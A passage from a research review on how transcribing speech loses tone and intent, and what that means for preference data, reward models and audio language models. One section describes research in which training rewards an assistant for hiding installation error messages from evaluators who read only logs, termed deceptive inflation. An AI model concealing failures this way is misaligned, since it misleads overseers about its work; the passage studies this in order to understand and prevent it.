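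None of these experiments was a direct test of the question. A direct test would record people making spoken requests and have annotators choose between the same two replies, some after hearing the request and others after reading it. The speakers could also say which reply they had wanted.

### Turning text preferences into speech

Even when no intent is lost, an answer that suits a reader may not suit a listener. Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024), in *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, had people rate 80 of GPT-4's answers both as text and as speech, on scales from 0 to 2. When people heard the answers instead of reading them, the average score for length fell from 1.70 to 1.44, for the amount of information from 1.72 to 1.59, and for ease of understanding from 1.84 to 1.77. When people marked an answer down for its length or amount of information, it was nearly always because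 there was too much.

Scores for relevance, helpfulness and correctness did not change significantly. This is only weak evidence that the medium doesn't affect them, because every average was at least 1.95 out of 2, which left almost no room for a difference to appear.

Cho and colleagues then had annotators listen to about 20,000 pairs of answers and choose the better one in each. They used the resulting dataset, SpeechPref, to train two small language models, Falcon and OLMo. They also gave the models instructions and examples based on advice for radio journalists, such as using simple sentences. In about three quarters of comparisons, listeners preferred the new answers to the original models' answers or called a tie. Shortening explained only part of the improvement. The best version of Falcon used simpler language than the original, but its answers averaged 51 words instead of 45. Answers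 can also be too short. When a user asked which nation had once ruled Goa, Falcon answered only "Portugal", and listeners preferred an answer that added some background.

Researchers still rarely collect listeners' judgments. *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (2025), a review of roughly 500 papers, found that only 6% used preferences directly, and those papers differed widely in how they collected preferences. Reading a text dataset aloud and reusing its labels is much cheaper than paying listeners, because the existing labels are free and each new comparison takes nearly twice as long by ear as by reading.

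The results of Broukhim and colleagues suggest that many clear preferences would hold when the replies are spoken. Close ones often would not, but a second panel of readers might not share them either, so a developer should drop them or collect more ratings, whether the replies are read or heard. Listeners can reverse even a large preference when the replies differ in length, formatting or stray text, as they did with the three fish facts, which readers had preferred by 34 points. It would be sensible to have listeners rejudge a sample of pairs that differ in these ways before voicing the whole dataset.

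*Ready to Speak* (2026) addresses part of this problem. It describes preference pairs for coffee orders and recipes in which one answer contains symbols, abbreviations, number shorthand or web addresses, and the other is ready for a speech synthesiser to read aloud. A reader may not mind "2 tbsp", but a synthesiser may mispronounce it. Training on such pairs corrects the wording but doesn't show how much information a listener wants.

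*Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a Japanese translation of SpeechPref, with the users' instructions spoken by a synthesiser. The original annotators listened to English, so this assumes that an answer that works by ear in English also works in Japanese. The training data also includes pairs in which the chosen answer scored at least 90 and more than 1.5 times as much as the rejected one. This wide margin removes near-ties, but it can't correct for anything the scores ignore.

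Voicing the instructions also adds a tone that the annotator who chose the preferred reply never heard. A synthesiser has to give the text "You're leaving already" some intonation, and it may produce a question when the user meant a reproach. If many recordings are like this, a system trained on them could learn that a user's tone of voice has no bearing on which reply is better.

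## What does a reward model learn when part of the intent is hidden?

A reward model that gets only the transcript of "You're leaving already" can't tell a question from a reproach, and a better language model can't fix this. The transcript comes from the recording, so it can't contain any information about the user's intent that the recording lacked, and it usually contains less. Information theorists call this the *data processing inequality*:

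MI(Y; T) ≤ MI(Y; A)

Here Y is the intent, A is the audio recording and T is the transcript. The rule holds for any method of transcription, by software or by a typist, as long as the recording is the only evidence of the intent used to make the transcript. The two sides are equal only if the transcript keeps everything in the recording that bears on the intent.

Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, calls the difference between the two sides of the inequality the acoustic surplus, which Yadavalli and colleagues estimated for sarcasm, emotion and questions. It is close to zero for tasks such as answering a factual question and larger for sarcasm. On 690 clips from television shows, a system that used transcripts was right about whether the speaker was sarcastic 60% of the time, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 68% of the time using the sound. But the inequality limits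 only the information available to a system, and a system given the sound may not make good use of it. Three smaller audio models in the same test scored between 53% and 61%.

*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) describes a test of whether a speaker's voice changes a system's decisions when it should. Three language models, including Claude Sonnet 5, worked from automatic transcripts and made almost the same decisions for a recording as for its words alone. The average shifts were 0.01 to 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero.

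Collecting more transcripts doesn't reveal how a particular user said a sentence. A million comparisons would only show, very precisely, what people prefer on average across all the ways of saying it. The earlier conversation can help because it adds information that doesn't come from the recording of that sentence.

### One sentence in two tones

Suppose an assistant has moved a meeting to Friday evening, and the user says, "Perfect, just what I needed." Reply A offers to send out the invitations. Reply B apologises and moves the meeting back. Suppose also, for illustration, that 80% of users who say this mean it and 20% are sarcastic, and that annotators who can hear the tone choose A for 90% of the sincere remarks and 10% of the sarcastic ones.

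Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 90% preference for A corresponds to a gap of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, between the two scores. A reward model that gets only the transcript can't separate the two kinds of request, so it fits a single pooled preference:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The gap falls to ln(0.74/0.26), or 1.05.

Now suppose the annotators also have only the transcript and take the words at face value. They choose A 90% of the time for everyone, and the gap stays at 2.20. The reward model favors A just as strongly for the fifth of users it gets wrong as for the rest, and no extra disagreement among the annotators reveals the mistake. Giving the reward model the audio doesn't help here, because the annotators' choices don't depend on tone.

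| Annotators | Input to the reward model | Share choosing A | Gap for sincere users | Gap for sarcastic users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hear the request | Audio | 90% or 10%, depending on tone | 2.20 | −2.20 |
| Hear the request | Text | 74% | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Read the request | Text | 90% | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Read the request | Audio | 90% | 2.20 | 2.20 |

A positive gap favours A. In every row except the top one, A outscores B for sarcastic users too, so training pushes the assistant towards A for everyone. Annotators who could hear the requests would prefer A in 74% of cases. If the assistant could also hear the tone and chose between A and B accordingly, they would prefer its reply in 90% of cases.

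The smaller gap of 1.05 doesn't make the assistant much more cautious. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that the later stage of training can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in behaviour. If A and B start out equally likely and the penalty for straying from the original model has a weight, β, of 0.1, a gap of 1.05 makes A about 35,000 times as likely as B.

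Disagreement among annotators does matter when there is a reply that suits both tones, such as "Shall I keep the new time?" Suppose annotators who hear the request prefer A to this question 60% of the time when the user is sincere and 5% when the user is sarcastic. Their pooled preference for A is 49%, so they choose the question slightly more often. Annotators who only read the request and assume it is sincere prefer A 60% of the time, so an assistant trained on their choices doesn't learn to ask.

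Context can recover some of the loss. Suppose that in 60% of sarcastic cases, but only 5% of sincere ones, the user has complained several times earlier in the conversation. After such complaints, the chance that "Perfect" is sarcastic rises from 20% to 75%, and annotators who hear the request prefer B 70% of the time. An assistant that chose B after complaints and A otherwise would give the preferred reply in about 80% of all cases, up from 74%.

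Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) analyse this kind of inference in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*. They treat a user's text as a partial view of hidden goals and feelings, and the system updates its estimate of these after each turn. Two conversations can therefore get different scores even if the latest message is the same. In their analysis, collecting more comparisons from people reduces one part of the error in the learned reward, but doesn't remove the part that comes from misjudging the hidden state. Their guarantee also requires errors in the estimate to fade as the conversation continues, which may not happen if an early misunderstanding shapes everything that follows.

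### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for any information that affects people's preferences but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the annotator's instructions or the day of the week. Tone of voice is hidden context when annotators hear a request but the reward model gets only the words. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) uses the term similarly and includes features of the situation.

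Their main result is that a reward model combines preferences across hidden contexts by a voting rule called the *Borda count*. A reply's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to another reply:

BC(a) = (1/n) Σ p(a preferred to b)

Here n is the number of possible replies, and the sum runs over all of them. The probabilities average over everything hidden, so p(A preferred to B) is 0.74 in the meeting example.

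Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Training stops when no change to any score would lower the penalty. At that point, each reply's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must rank the replies by their actual win rates.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each reply any score, but real reward models use the same parameters for all replies. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that a simple model of this kind can misrank two replies even when every annotator agrees on which is better. It is also rare for many users to say the same sentence and get the same two replies, so in practice the pooling happens across similar requests that the model can't tell apart.

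The Borda count can pick a winner other than the majority's favourite. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red above green and green above blue, and three people rank blue above red and red above green. Blue is the favourite of three out of five, but red has 7 wins in pairwise comparisons to blue's 6, because nobody ranks red last. If the five people were five equally common tones, red would be a reply that is tolerable in all of them. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic criticism that the rule favours bland options, but a bland reply such as a clarifying question may be the right choice for an assistant that can't hear the tone.

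A more serious problem is that a comparison records which reply the annotator preferred, but not how much better it was. Suppose the invitations would go to the whole company, so that A is much worse for sarcastic users, with a gap of −10 instead of −2.20. Annotators would almost never choose A for them, but this only lowers the pooled preference for A from 74% to 72%. The reward model still scores A higher, by 0.94, even though the average gap across all users is 0.8 × 2.20 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.24, so B is better on average.

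Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a college admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grants less often, which is slightly more convenient for most users and much worse for those who need the money. The researchers prove that no method can always rank responses by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, also find that some limits remain even when the preference data is ideal. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that giving more weight to strong preferences could let a few people with extreme views decide the outcome.

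Developers can look for hidden context in the disagreement it causes. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score, then calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that the model's input explains. They used an Anthropic dataset in which annotators had judged some replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. One type of model had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The drop was a sign that the input didn't include which of the two standards the annotators were applying.

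The range of scores can also guide training. The researchers tested another type of model on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. When they judged each reply by the low end of its range, the share of prompts for which the harmful answer outscored the safe one fell from 32.1% to 13.4%. The model's accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons stayed at 66.2%. A similar rule could favour "Shall I keep the new time?" over a reply that is excellent for one tone of voice and terrible for another. But the rule needs annotators who heard the tone. If they only read the words and all assumed the same tone, the range would be narrow in the cases where the developer needs a warning.

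### Does majority voting help?

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that the Borda result need not be bad news for RLHF. They try to explain why RLHF works well in practice although, in theory, it violates nearly all the standard requirements for a fair voting rule. They note that developers usually ask only one person about each pair of replies. They prove that, under that condition, if one reply would win a majority vote against each of the others, the reward model gives it the highest score. When several people judge each pair, developers can get the same guarantee by taking a majority vote before training.

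This answers the objection that the majority's favourite can lose, as blue did, but it doesn't help a minority whose tone the reward model can't detect. In the meeting example, a majority vote on the pooled choices would turn a 74% preference for A into a unanimous one, removing the only trace of the sarcastic users. Halpern and colleagues observe that many developers already take such votes and treat the disagreement as noise.

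Researchers also dispute how much benefit RLHF loses when people want different things. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) compares the average benefit of the best possible policy with that of the trained one in the worst case. It finds that RLHF can do exponentially worse than Nash learning from human feedback, a method that trains on pairwise preferences directly instead of first reducing them to scores. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, reply that RLHF does reasonably well if developers clip extreme rewards. Halpern and colleagues define this measure relative to the best policy for a given prompt. If the prompt is a transcript, even a policy with a perfect result would choose replies in the same way for sincere and sarcastic users who said the same words.

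Halpern and colleagues also review ways to get more information from annotators. How long someone takes to choose can indicate how strongly they feel, and under some conditions two comparisons from each person are enough to identify the different types of preference in a population. By analogy, a developer who couldn't store the audio could still record which comparisons came from the same recording. Someone who prefers B to A after hearing a request will probably also prefer an apology to a cheerful confirmation, and preferences that occur together like this could show that one transcript covers two kinds of request.

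Hidden traits can also mislead a reward model by affecting which requests end up in the data. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) gives the example of a user's expertise, which may influence both the texts in the dataset and the user's preferences. Something similar could happen with speech. If people in a hurry dictate short requests and want short answers, the reward model may learn to favor short answers to all short requests, even when a relaxed user speaks briefly but wants a longer answer.

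### When annotators miss the tone as well

Siththaranjan and colleagues mostly study what happens when the reward model lacks information, while *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the human evaluators do. The paper assumes a single evaluator with fixed preferences, who sees part of what an AI system did, forms a belief about the rest and chooses according to the expected value of each option.

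In the meeting example, an annotator who reads the request and knows that a fifth of such remarks are sarcastic would average the two gaps:

0.8 × 2.20 + 0.2 × (−2.20) = 1.32

This annotator would choose A about 79% of the time, compared with 90% for one who never considers sarcasm. An annotator who knows how common sarcasm is would therefore be less confident, but still couldn't tell from that which users were sarcastic.

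Even a developer who knew exactly what annotators believed couldn't always work out what people want. If A became 1 point better for sincere users and 4 points worse for sarcastic users, the average gap would still be 1.32, because 0.8 × 1 equals 0.2 × 4. Annotators would make the same choices as before, so no number of comparisons could distinguish the two cases. Lang and colleagues call this uncertainty the *ambiguity* and prove exactly when it disappears.

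Lang and colleagues also show what can go wrong when an AI system has access to information its evaluators can't see. In one example, an assistant installs software and the evaluator reads only the log. Hiding the error messages makes a failed installation look better, so training can reward hiding them. They call this *deceptive inflation*. The opposite problem is *overjustification*, when a system puts too much effort into looking good. They compare it to a PhD student who uses the whole weekly meeting to describe last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that if evaluators' limited view leads RLHF to a worse policy than the best one, that policy must show at least one of the two problems. The proof assumes that what evaluators see depends only on what happened, not on chance.

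Voice assistants could have both problems if their evaluators read transcripts. The evaluators would overrate kind words spoken in an impatient voice. The assistant might also learn to say "I understand how frustrating this must be" when a gentle tone would have been enough, because the evaluators can't hear the tone. Lang and colleagues tested their theory on small simulated tasks, not on voice assistants, so these are only possibilities. If the assistant also gets only a transcript of the user's request, it can't exploit the missing tone, and the problem is that both it and the evaluators have guessed the user's intent wrong.

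In three of four simulations, accounting for the evaluator's limited view led to the best policy, although Lang and colleagues attributed one of these results to luck. The method requires a good model of what evaluators believe, which is hard to get for real people. For some cases, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests the simpler step of training the reward model only on what the evaluator could see. This would stop an audio reward model from linking sounds to choices that people made without hearing them. It can't recover the tone, so developers who want a reward model that responds to tone need to let annotators hear the request.

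Hearing the recording removes some uncertainty, but annotators can still be unsure what the speaker meant or how the speaker will take the reply. *RLHS* (2025) argues that RLHF can go wrong whenever people are very uncertain, whether because they can't see what happened or because they can't predict what will happen next.

### Random and systematic loss

Missing information does less damage if it affects all replies alike. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under a few mild conditions, the reward model still ranks replies by their average benefit if the hidden context adds an independent random amount to each reply's value, drawn from the same distribution for all replies. The scores do move closer together. An annotator's blind choice between two guesses about the kitchen mugs comes close to this case.

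In the meeting example, by contrast, sarcasm always makes A worse and B better. But careless annotators could give the reward model the same data. If every user were sincere and annotators pressed the wrong button a fifth of the time, they would choose A in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of comparisons, as before, and the gap would again be 1.05. A would then be the better reply for every user, and the developer would only need more comparisons, roughly six times as many as with careful annotators, to be equally sure that A is ahead. If the users were sarcastic instead, more comparisons would make the developer more certain of a reply that is wrong for one user in five.

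Broukhim and colleagues found that individual ratings vary widely even when everyone has the same information, so a developer can't assume that a 74% preference comes from a hidden tone. The developer could check by having several people listen to each recording. Sarcasm would lead most listeners to choose B for the same recordings, while careless clicks would be scattered across all of them.

An unreliable cue can be much better than none. Suppose a speech recogniser adds a question mark to 70% of questions and mistakenly to 20% of statements. Transcripts with and without the mark then contain different mixtures of questions and statements. If the developer knows these mixtures and people's preferences for both kinds of transcript, they have two equations and can solve for what people want in each case. Without any question marks, they have only one equation. Lang and colleagues prove a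 general version of this result for evaluators whose observations are all noisy and who reason correctly about the noise. The developer still can't be sure whether a particular unmarked transcript was a question or a statement, but the reward model can learn that the two need different replies.

### Whose intent goes missing?

Unlike random errors, which affect everyone occasionally, systematic loss keeps affecting the same people. Signers are probably the worst affected, since the model that Karabüklü and colleagues tested strongly favoured statements over yes/no questions. If a signer asks a question but the annotator and the reward model both get "The girl fell", the annotator's choices contain no sign of the error, as in the bottom two rows of the table.

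People who are often sarcastic have a similar but less severe problem, because context and wording sometimes reveal what they mean. With the preferences in the meeting example, A wins as long as fewer than half of the users are sarcastic, though a larger sarcastic group creates more disagreement for the developer to notice.

The loss also depends on the language. Dryer's *Polar Questions*, in the *World Atlas of Language Structures*, classifies 955 languages by how they mark yes/no questions. In 173 of them (18%), intonation is the only marking. This group includes Yoruba (*Yoruba / Polar Questions*) and Catalan (*Catalan / Polar Questions*). Most of the others use a particle or a verb form that a transcript would keep. Only 13 use word order, which the accompanying chapter, also titled *Polar Questions*, describes as largely confined to Europe. Haspelmath's *Polar questions* lists another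 35 pidgin and creole languages in which intonation is the only marking, and 36 in which it is one of several options.

These figures count languages, not speakers, so they don't show how many people are affected. They do suggest that results for English may understate the loss in languages that rely on intonation alone, since English word order marks many questions without it. The loss also depends on the recogniser, because a correct question mark restores the distinction between questions and statements in Yoruba as well as in English. If a recogniser punctuated one language well and another badly, speakers of the two languages would have unequal chances of getting an answer.

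### Can users put their intent into words?

People who type to an AI system know that it can't hear them, so they may say what they mean. Someone who would sigh "Perfect" in conversation can type "No, move it back". The data processing inequality still holds, because the user has put the information into the words before any processing. If most users did this, transcripts would lose far less than tests on natural conversation suggest.

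Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a theory that helps explain when this works. They treat human behaviour as evidence of what someone wants, on the assumption that people tend to choose the best of the options open to them:

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here c is the option the person chose, r(c) is the expected reward of what it leads to, and the sum runs over all the options c′. This β measures how reliably people choose the best option and is unrelated to the β in the RLHF training objective. Using the formula requires knowing the options and what each one would lead to.

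Comparing two replies is the simplest case, because the annotator can see both options, and the formula becomes Bradley-Terry. With language, the options are all the things the person could have said. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still, but a person who wanted that would have asked for it, so the robot can infer that it should keep going by another route.

The same reasoning leads to the wrong conclusion if the system has the wrong list of options. A user who wants the meeting moved back can type "Undo that" or say "Perfect" sarcastically. If the system's list contains only strings of words, it will infer that an unhappy user would have chosen "Undo that", and take "Perfect" as strong evidence of satisfaction. The better the system is at this kind of inference, the more confident its mistake will be. Jeon and colleagues warn that a system may get a set of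 options wrong when it can't observe the set directly.

The argument that users adapt is therefore strongest for typing, where words are the only option and the user knows it. It applies to dictation too, if users think about how the text will read. But the e-mail experiments of Kruger and colleagues showed that people are poor judges of how their text will read.

The argument is weaker for live voice conversation, where people reasonably expect the system to hear how they sound. They may not adapt even when they know a channel is limited, as the audio-only calls in Ghaleb and colleagues' object game suggest. The argument also does not apply to recordings of people talking to each other, since those speakers were not addressing an AI system.

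Signers can't adapt in the same way, because they have already asked the question in full by raising their brows. They could add a question sign if their language has one, or type in English, but then they would be changing their grammar or switching languages to suit the system. Requests that deaf people type in English also add nothing to the preference data for signed requests.

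## Do models that hear the voice act on it?

A system that gets the recording of "You're leaving already" may still answer as if it had only the words, as the three smaller models in Billa's sarcasm test seem to have done. They could have lost the information in the sound, or failed to use it, at several points between the recording and the answer.

### From sound wave to answer

A *cascade* is a voice system that transcribes speech and passes only the text to a language model. An *audio language model* takes sound as input instead of a transcript. Most have three parts. The *encoder* turns the sound wave into a sequence of vectors, each a long list of numbers describing a short stretch of sound. The *projector* converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The *language model* then processes them along with any written instructions and produces an answer.

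Developers often combine the encoder from the speech recogniser Whisper with a language model trained on text. Neither part's original training depended much on tone. A few newer models, such as Google's Gemma-4 12B, have no separate encoder and feed short pieces of the sound wave into the language model through a projector.

Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, distinguish three ways in which such a model can get a tone wrong. The encoder or projector may lose the cue, so that the rise in pitch never reaches the language model. The language model may receive the cue but misread it, and treat a question as a statement. Or it may represent the cue correctly but give an answer that hardly depends on it, which Peng and Nuchged call *underuse*. The user gets the same wrong answer in all three cases, but a developer needs to know which failure caused it, because a better encoder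 would help with a lost cue but do little about underuse.

### Looking for the tone inside the model

Peng and Nuchged tested four open models of 5 to 9 billion parameters, using recordings in which the tone changes but the words stay the same or nearly the same. For questions, they used 430 recordings of 72 speakers from across the United Kingdom reading three short sentences, such as "You remembered the lilies", both as statements and as questions. For emotion, they used two collections in which actors say fixed sentences in a happy, sad, angry or neutral voice.

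To find out whether a cue had survived the encoder and projector, they trained a *linear probe*, a very simple classifier that gives each possible label a score:

scores = W · h + b

Here h is the average of the model's vectors for a recording, and W and b are weights fitted to labelled examples. The probe picks the label with the highest score. Because it only takes weighted sums of the numbers in h, a good result means that the cue is present in a form that is easy to extract. The researchers tested each probe on speakers who were not in its training data. They also compared it with a probe on the same network with random weights, since even an untrained network preserves some information about the sound.

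At the projector's output, the probes distinguished questions from statements 71% to 81% of the time, compared with 51% to 58% for the untrained networks. For emotion, with four options, they were right 69% to 92% of the time in three of the models. The exception was Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal, where they did no better than with random weights, so the information about emotion had been lost before it reached the language model.

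The next step was to look inside the language model with a method called the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step early, to the vector at the position where the answer is about to appear. The method then compares the scores for words like "question" and "statement". In eight of the eleven usable combinations of model and recordings, a recording of a question got a higher "question" score than a recording of a statement at least 81% of the time.

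Finally, Peng and Nuchged asked the models to label each sentence under three conditions: with the transcript alone, with the recording, and with the transcript plus a written note such as "(asking a question)". They then calculated how much of the note's benefit the recording provided:

recovery = (recording − transcript) / (transcript with note − transcript)

For intonation, each term is the share of questions that the model labelled as questions. If a model scored 10% from the transcript, 40% from the recording and 100% with the note, its recovery would be a third.

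| Model | Questions | Emotion, CREMA-D recordings | Emotion, VESUS recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 36% | 48% | 24% (partly misread) |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 31% | 23% (cue lost) | 16% (cue lost) |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 30% | 92% (close to full use) | 43% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0% | left out, since the model had trained on them | 59% |

The seven percentages without a comment are the cases that Peng and Nuchged classed as underuse. DeSTA2.5-Audio is the clearest case. A linear classifier could separate questions from statements perfectly using internal vectors from the model's late layers, yet the model answered "statement" for every recording unless the prompt contained the note.

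The other conclusions about intonation are less certain. In those three models, a linear classifier could extract only 0.23 to 0.41 bits of information, out of a possible 1 bit, from the late vectors about whether a sentence was a question, and for Audio Flamingo 3 the margin of error includes zero. The written note also states the answer, while a recording only provides evidence for it. Some readings may have been hard to judge by ear, and no human listeners took the same test. A recovery of 36% therefore doesn't mean that the model had the other 64% available and failed to use it.

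### Why pushing the answer doesn't repair it

If a model represents anger and doesn't report it, perhaps an engineer could strengthen the signal. Peng and Nuchged tried this by calculating the average internal vector for angry recordings and for neutral ones, and adding the difference to the vector at the answer position:

h ← h + α (μ_angry − μ_neutral)

The number α sets the strength of the push. The same method was also tested on happy and sad voices and on questions and statements. In all 18 combinations tested, the push moved the answer in the intended direction. Qwen2.5-Omni labelled 37% of the angry CREMA-D recordings as angry without the push, and all of them with α set to 2. This is evidence that the internal signal can control the answer and isn't just a by-product that a probe picks up.

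Every recording gets the same push, so the push is not a repair. Suppose a model answers "angry" when an internal score is above zero, and that two angry recordings score −1 and −3 while two neutral ones score −2 and −4. Adding 1.5 to every score corrects one angry recording and leaves both neutral ones below zero. Adding 3.5 corrects both angry recordings, but one neutral recording now counts as angry too. The order of the scores stays the same, so the push can't separate angry voices from neutral ones any better than the model already did. Peng and Nuchged report that the model wrongly answered "angry" for some recordings when the push was strong enough to catch every angry voice.

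A small push can still help if a model's only problem is that it gives one of the answers too rarely. The sign language model tested by Karabüklü and colleagues may have had this problem with yes/no questions. The researchers also replaced the internal vector of one recording with that of a matching recording in the opposite tone. The answers again shifted as expected, but choosing the replacement requires already knowing the right tone.

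### Frustrated users and unchanged answers

Few users would ask a model to label tones. Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, gave eight models ordinary tasks from users who sounded frustrated. They took 353 questions from standard tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and instruction following. A language model rewrote each question in frustrated wording, with additions like "can you just actually read this carefully", while keeping the task the same. A synthesiser then read the original and rewritten questions in both a neutral and a frustrated voice, which made 1,412 recordings. The models included Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and two small open models.

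The frustrated voice made little difference to the answers. Accuracy changed by between −2.6 and +7.7 percentage points, and only the largest change, an improvement in Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash, was clearly larger than chance would explain. A cascade, which answers from a transcript alone, would pass the same test because the two voices produce the same transcript. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that stays helpful when the user sounds frustrated from one that doesn't detect the frustration.

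So Luo and colleagues also played each recording to the models with an instruction to ignore the words and label the voice "neutral" or "frustrated". When the wording was neutral and the voice frustrated, the models labelled the voice "frustrated" in at most 3.1% of recordings. When the wording was frustrated and the voice neutral, they labelled it "frustrated" in 40% to 75% of recordings.

Combining the two tests gives four possible results:

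| | Accuracy stays about the same | Accuracy changes |
|---|---|---|
| The model detects the frustration | Genuine robustness | The frustration affects the answers |
| The model doesn't detect it | No evidence about robustness | The voice affects the answers undetected |

For frustrated wording, all eight models belong in the top left. For the frustrated voice, seven belong in the bottom left, and MiMo-V2.6-Flash belongs in the bottom right. If a new version of a model in the bottom left can detect frustrated users, it may start giving them worse answers. The old version's unchanged accuracy doesn't show whether this will happen, so a developer would have to test again after each update.

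The researchers also played Gemini 3.8 Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro both versions of 100 items and asked which sounded more frustrated. Gemini chose correctly 50% of the time and MiMo 53%, about what guessing would give. So, at least for these two models, the result isn't explained by their detecting a difference too slight to label "frustrated".

People did somewhat better. Ten listeners judged 15-second excerpts correctly 65.3% of the time, labelling 56% of the frustrated excerpts and 25% of the neutral ones as frustrated. The frustration was mild. The synthesiser had been instructed to sound "strongly frustrated", but an emotion recogniser labelled 82% of those recordings neutral. When actors expressed strong anger, seven of the eight models detected it in 73% to 100% of clips, with no false alarms. The exception, Muse Spark 1.3, detected it in 21%. The models therefore struggle mainly with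 faint cues. Real users who are annoyed with an assistant may sound angrier than this synthesiser, but probably less angry than an actor.

For some models, the voice affected the label when the words agreed with it. In MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the frustrated voice raised the rate of "frustrated" labels by about five points more under frustrated wording than under neutral wording. A human listener who already suspects irritation may also need less evidence from the voice. But this pattern means that the models are most likely to miss users who word things politely and show annoyance only in their voice.

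The title's claim that the models *hear* frustration rests on the two open models, whose internal vectors the researchers could examine. A probe on the encoder picked the frustrated recording out of a pair 67% of the time in one model and 69% in the other. Probe accuracy fell to 61% and 54% at the point where the answer appears. A classifier using 18 basic measurements of the sound also got 67%, so the encoders held about as much information about frustration as a simple analysis of the recording. This is modest evidence that two small models underuse the cue. Nobody outside the companies can run the same check on the commercial models, which may have lost the cue much earlier in processing.

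### When the words and the voice disagree

*Text dominance* is an audio language model's tendency to follow the words when the voice conveys something else. Experiments on it take the misleading words from different sources, so they don't all measure the same thing.

*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) began by testing five models that accept audio on sentences whose words convey no emotion, such as "It's eleven o'clock", spoken by actors in emotional voices. The models chose the right emotion 16.5% to 34.9% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing, and tended to answer "neutral". When given the transcript as well as the recording, Qwen2.5-Omni fell from 34.0% to 19.8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 34.9% to 41.7%.

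But the words can't fully explain the models' poor results. Chen and colleagues also played the models laughs, sighs and other wordless sounds. The models scored only 15.7% to 22.7%, below the 32.6% they would have scored by always choosing the most common emotion. Developers have since replaced most of these models.

*DEAF* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests models with misleading text from two sources. In one condition, a synthetic voice says something sad in a happy tone. In another, the words and the tone agree, but the written prompt contains a false description, such as "The speaker sounds cheerful and upbeat in this recording". A third condition combines the two. The best of seven models identified the tone in 14.6% of recordings when only the spoken words were misleading, in 25.9% when only the prompt was, and in 3.4% when both were. Random guessing among the four emotions would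 have scored 25%, so the two lower scores show that the text drew the models towards the wrong answer.

OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio mostly repeated whatever emotion the prompt stated, doing so 93.6% of the time when that emotion was right and 94.8% of the time when it was wrong. When the prompt gave no description, the model followed the spoken words in 64.7% of recordings.

Even people had trouble identifying the intended emotion in these recordings. Four annotators judged a sample of 100, and 51.7% of their votes matched it, rising to 69.4% on recordings where at least three annotators agreed. Synthetic speech can sound strange when the words and tone clash, and a listener may reasonably take a cheerful voice with sad words for irony or a brave face. A perfect score would therefore not be a fair standard, though the models still did far worse than people. People identified age and gender from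 the voice every time, while the best model managed 72.8% when the spoken words suggested a different age or gender.

In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) tested six models on recordings paired with a written prompt that misstates the speaker's emotion. For example, an actor says a neutral sentence in a happy voice, and the prompt states "The speaker's emotion is angry", warns that this description may be wrong and asks the model to classify the emotion. On average, the models gave the false description as their answer in 78% of cases, or 86% if sarcasm is left out. This doesn't measure how often a model believes a user's words over their tone, because the conflict comes from the written prompt. A voice assistant wouldn't normally receive a sentence like that unless its own software had mislabelled the user's emotion.

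Banerjee and colleagues traced how the false claim reached the answer in one model, Qwen2-Audio. A probe could identify the speaker's gender perfectly from the vectors passed to the language model, so some information about the voice had reached it, although gender is a much easier cue than emotion. Language models use a mechanism called *attention* to draw on earlier parts of their input. Blocking attention from the answer to the false claim had no effect in a multiple-choice test, because the model had already copied the claim into its vectors for the question and the options.

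When the model described the emotion in its own words, the researchers could block each new word from drawing on the claim in the middle layers. This cut the share of descriptions that named the false emotion from 100% to 38%, and half now named the true one. They tested only a few recordings, and the block would also remove a correct description. But the contrast is a reason to be cautious about multiple-choice tests, which make up much of this evidence. An assistant talks to users in free-form sentences, where the same model may handle the voice differently.

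### Calls in which the voice should change the decision

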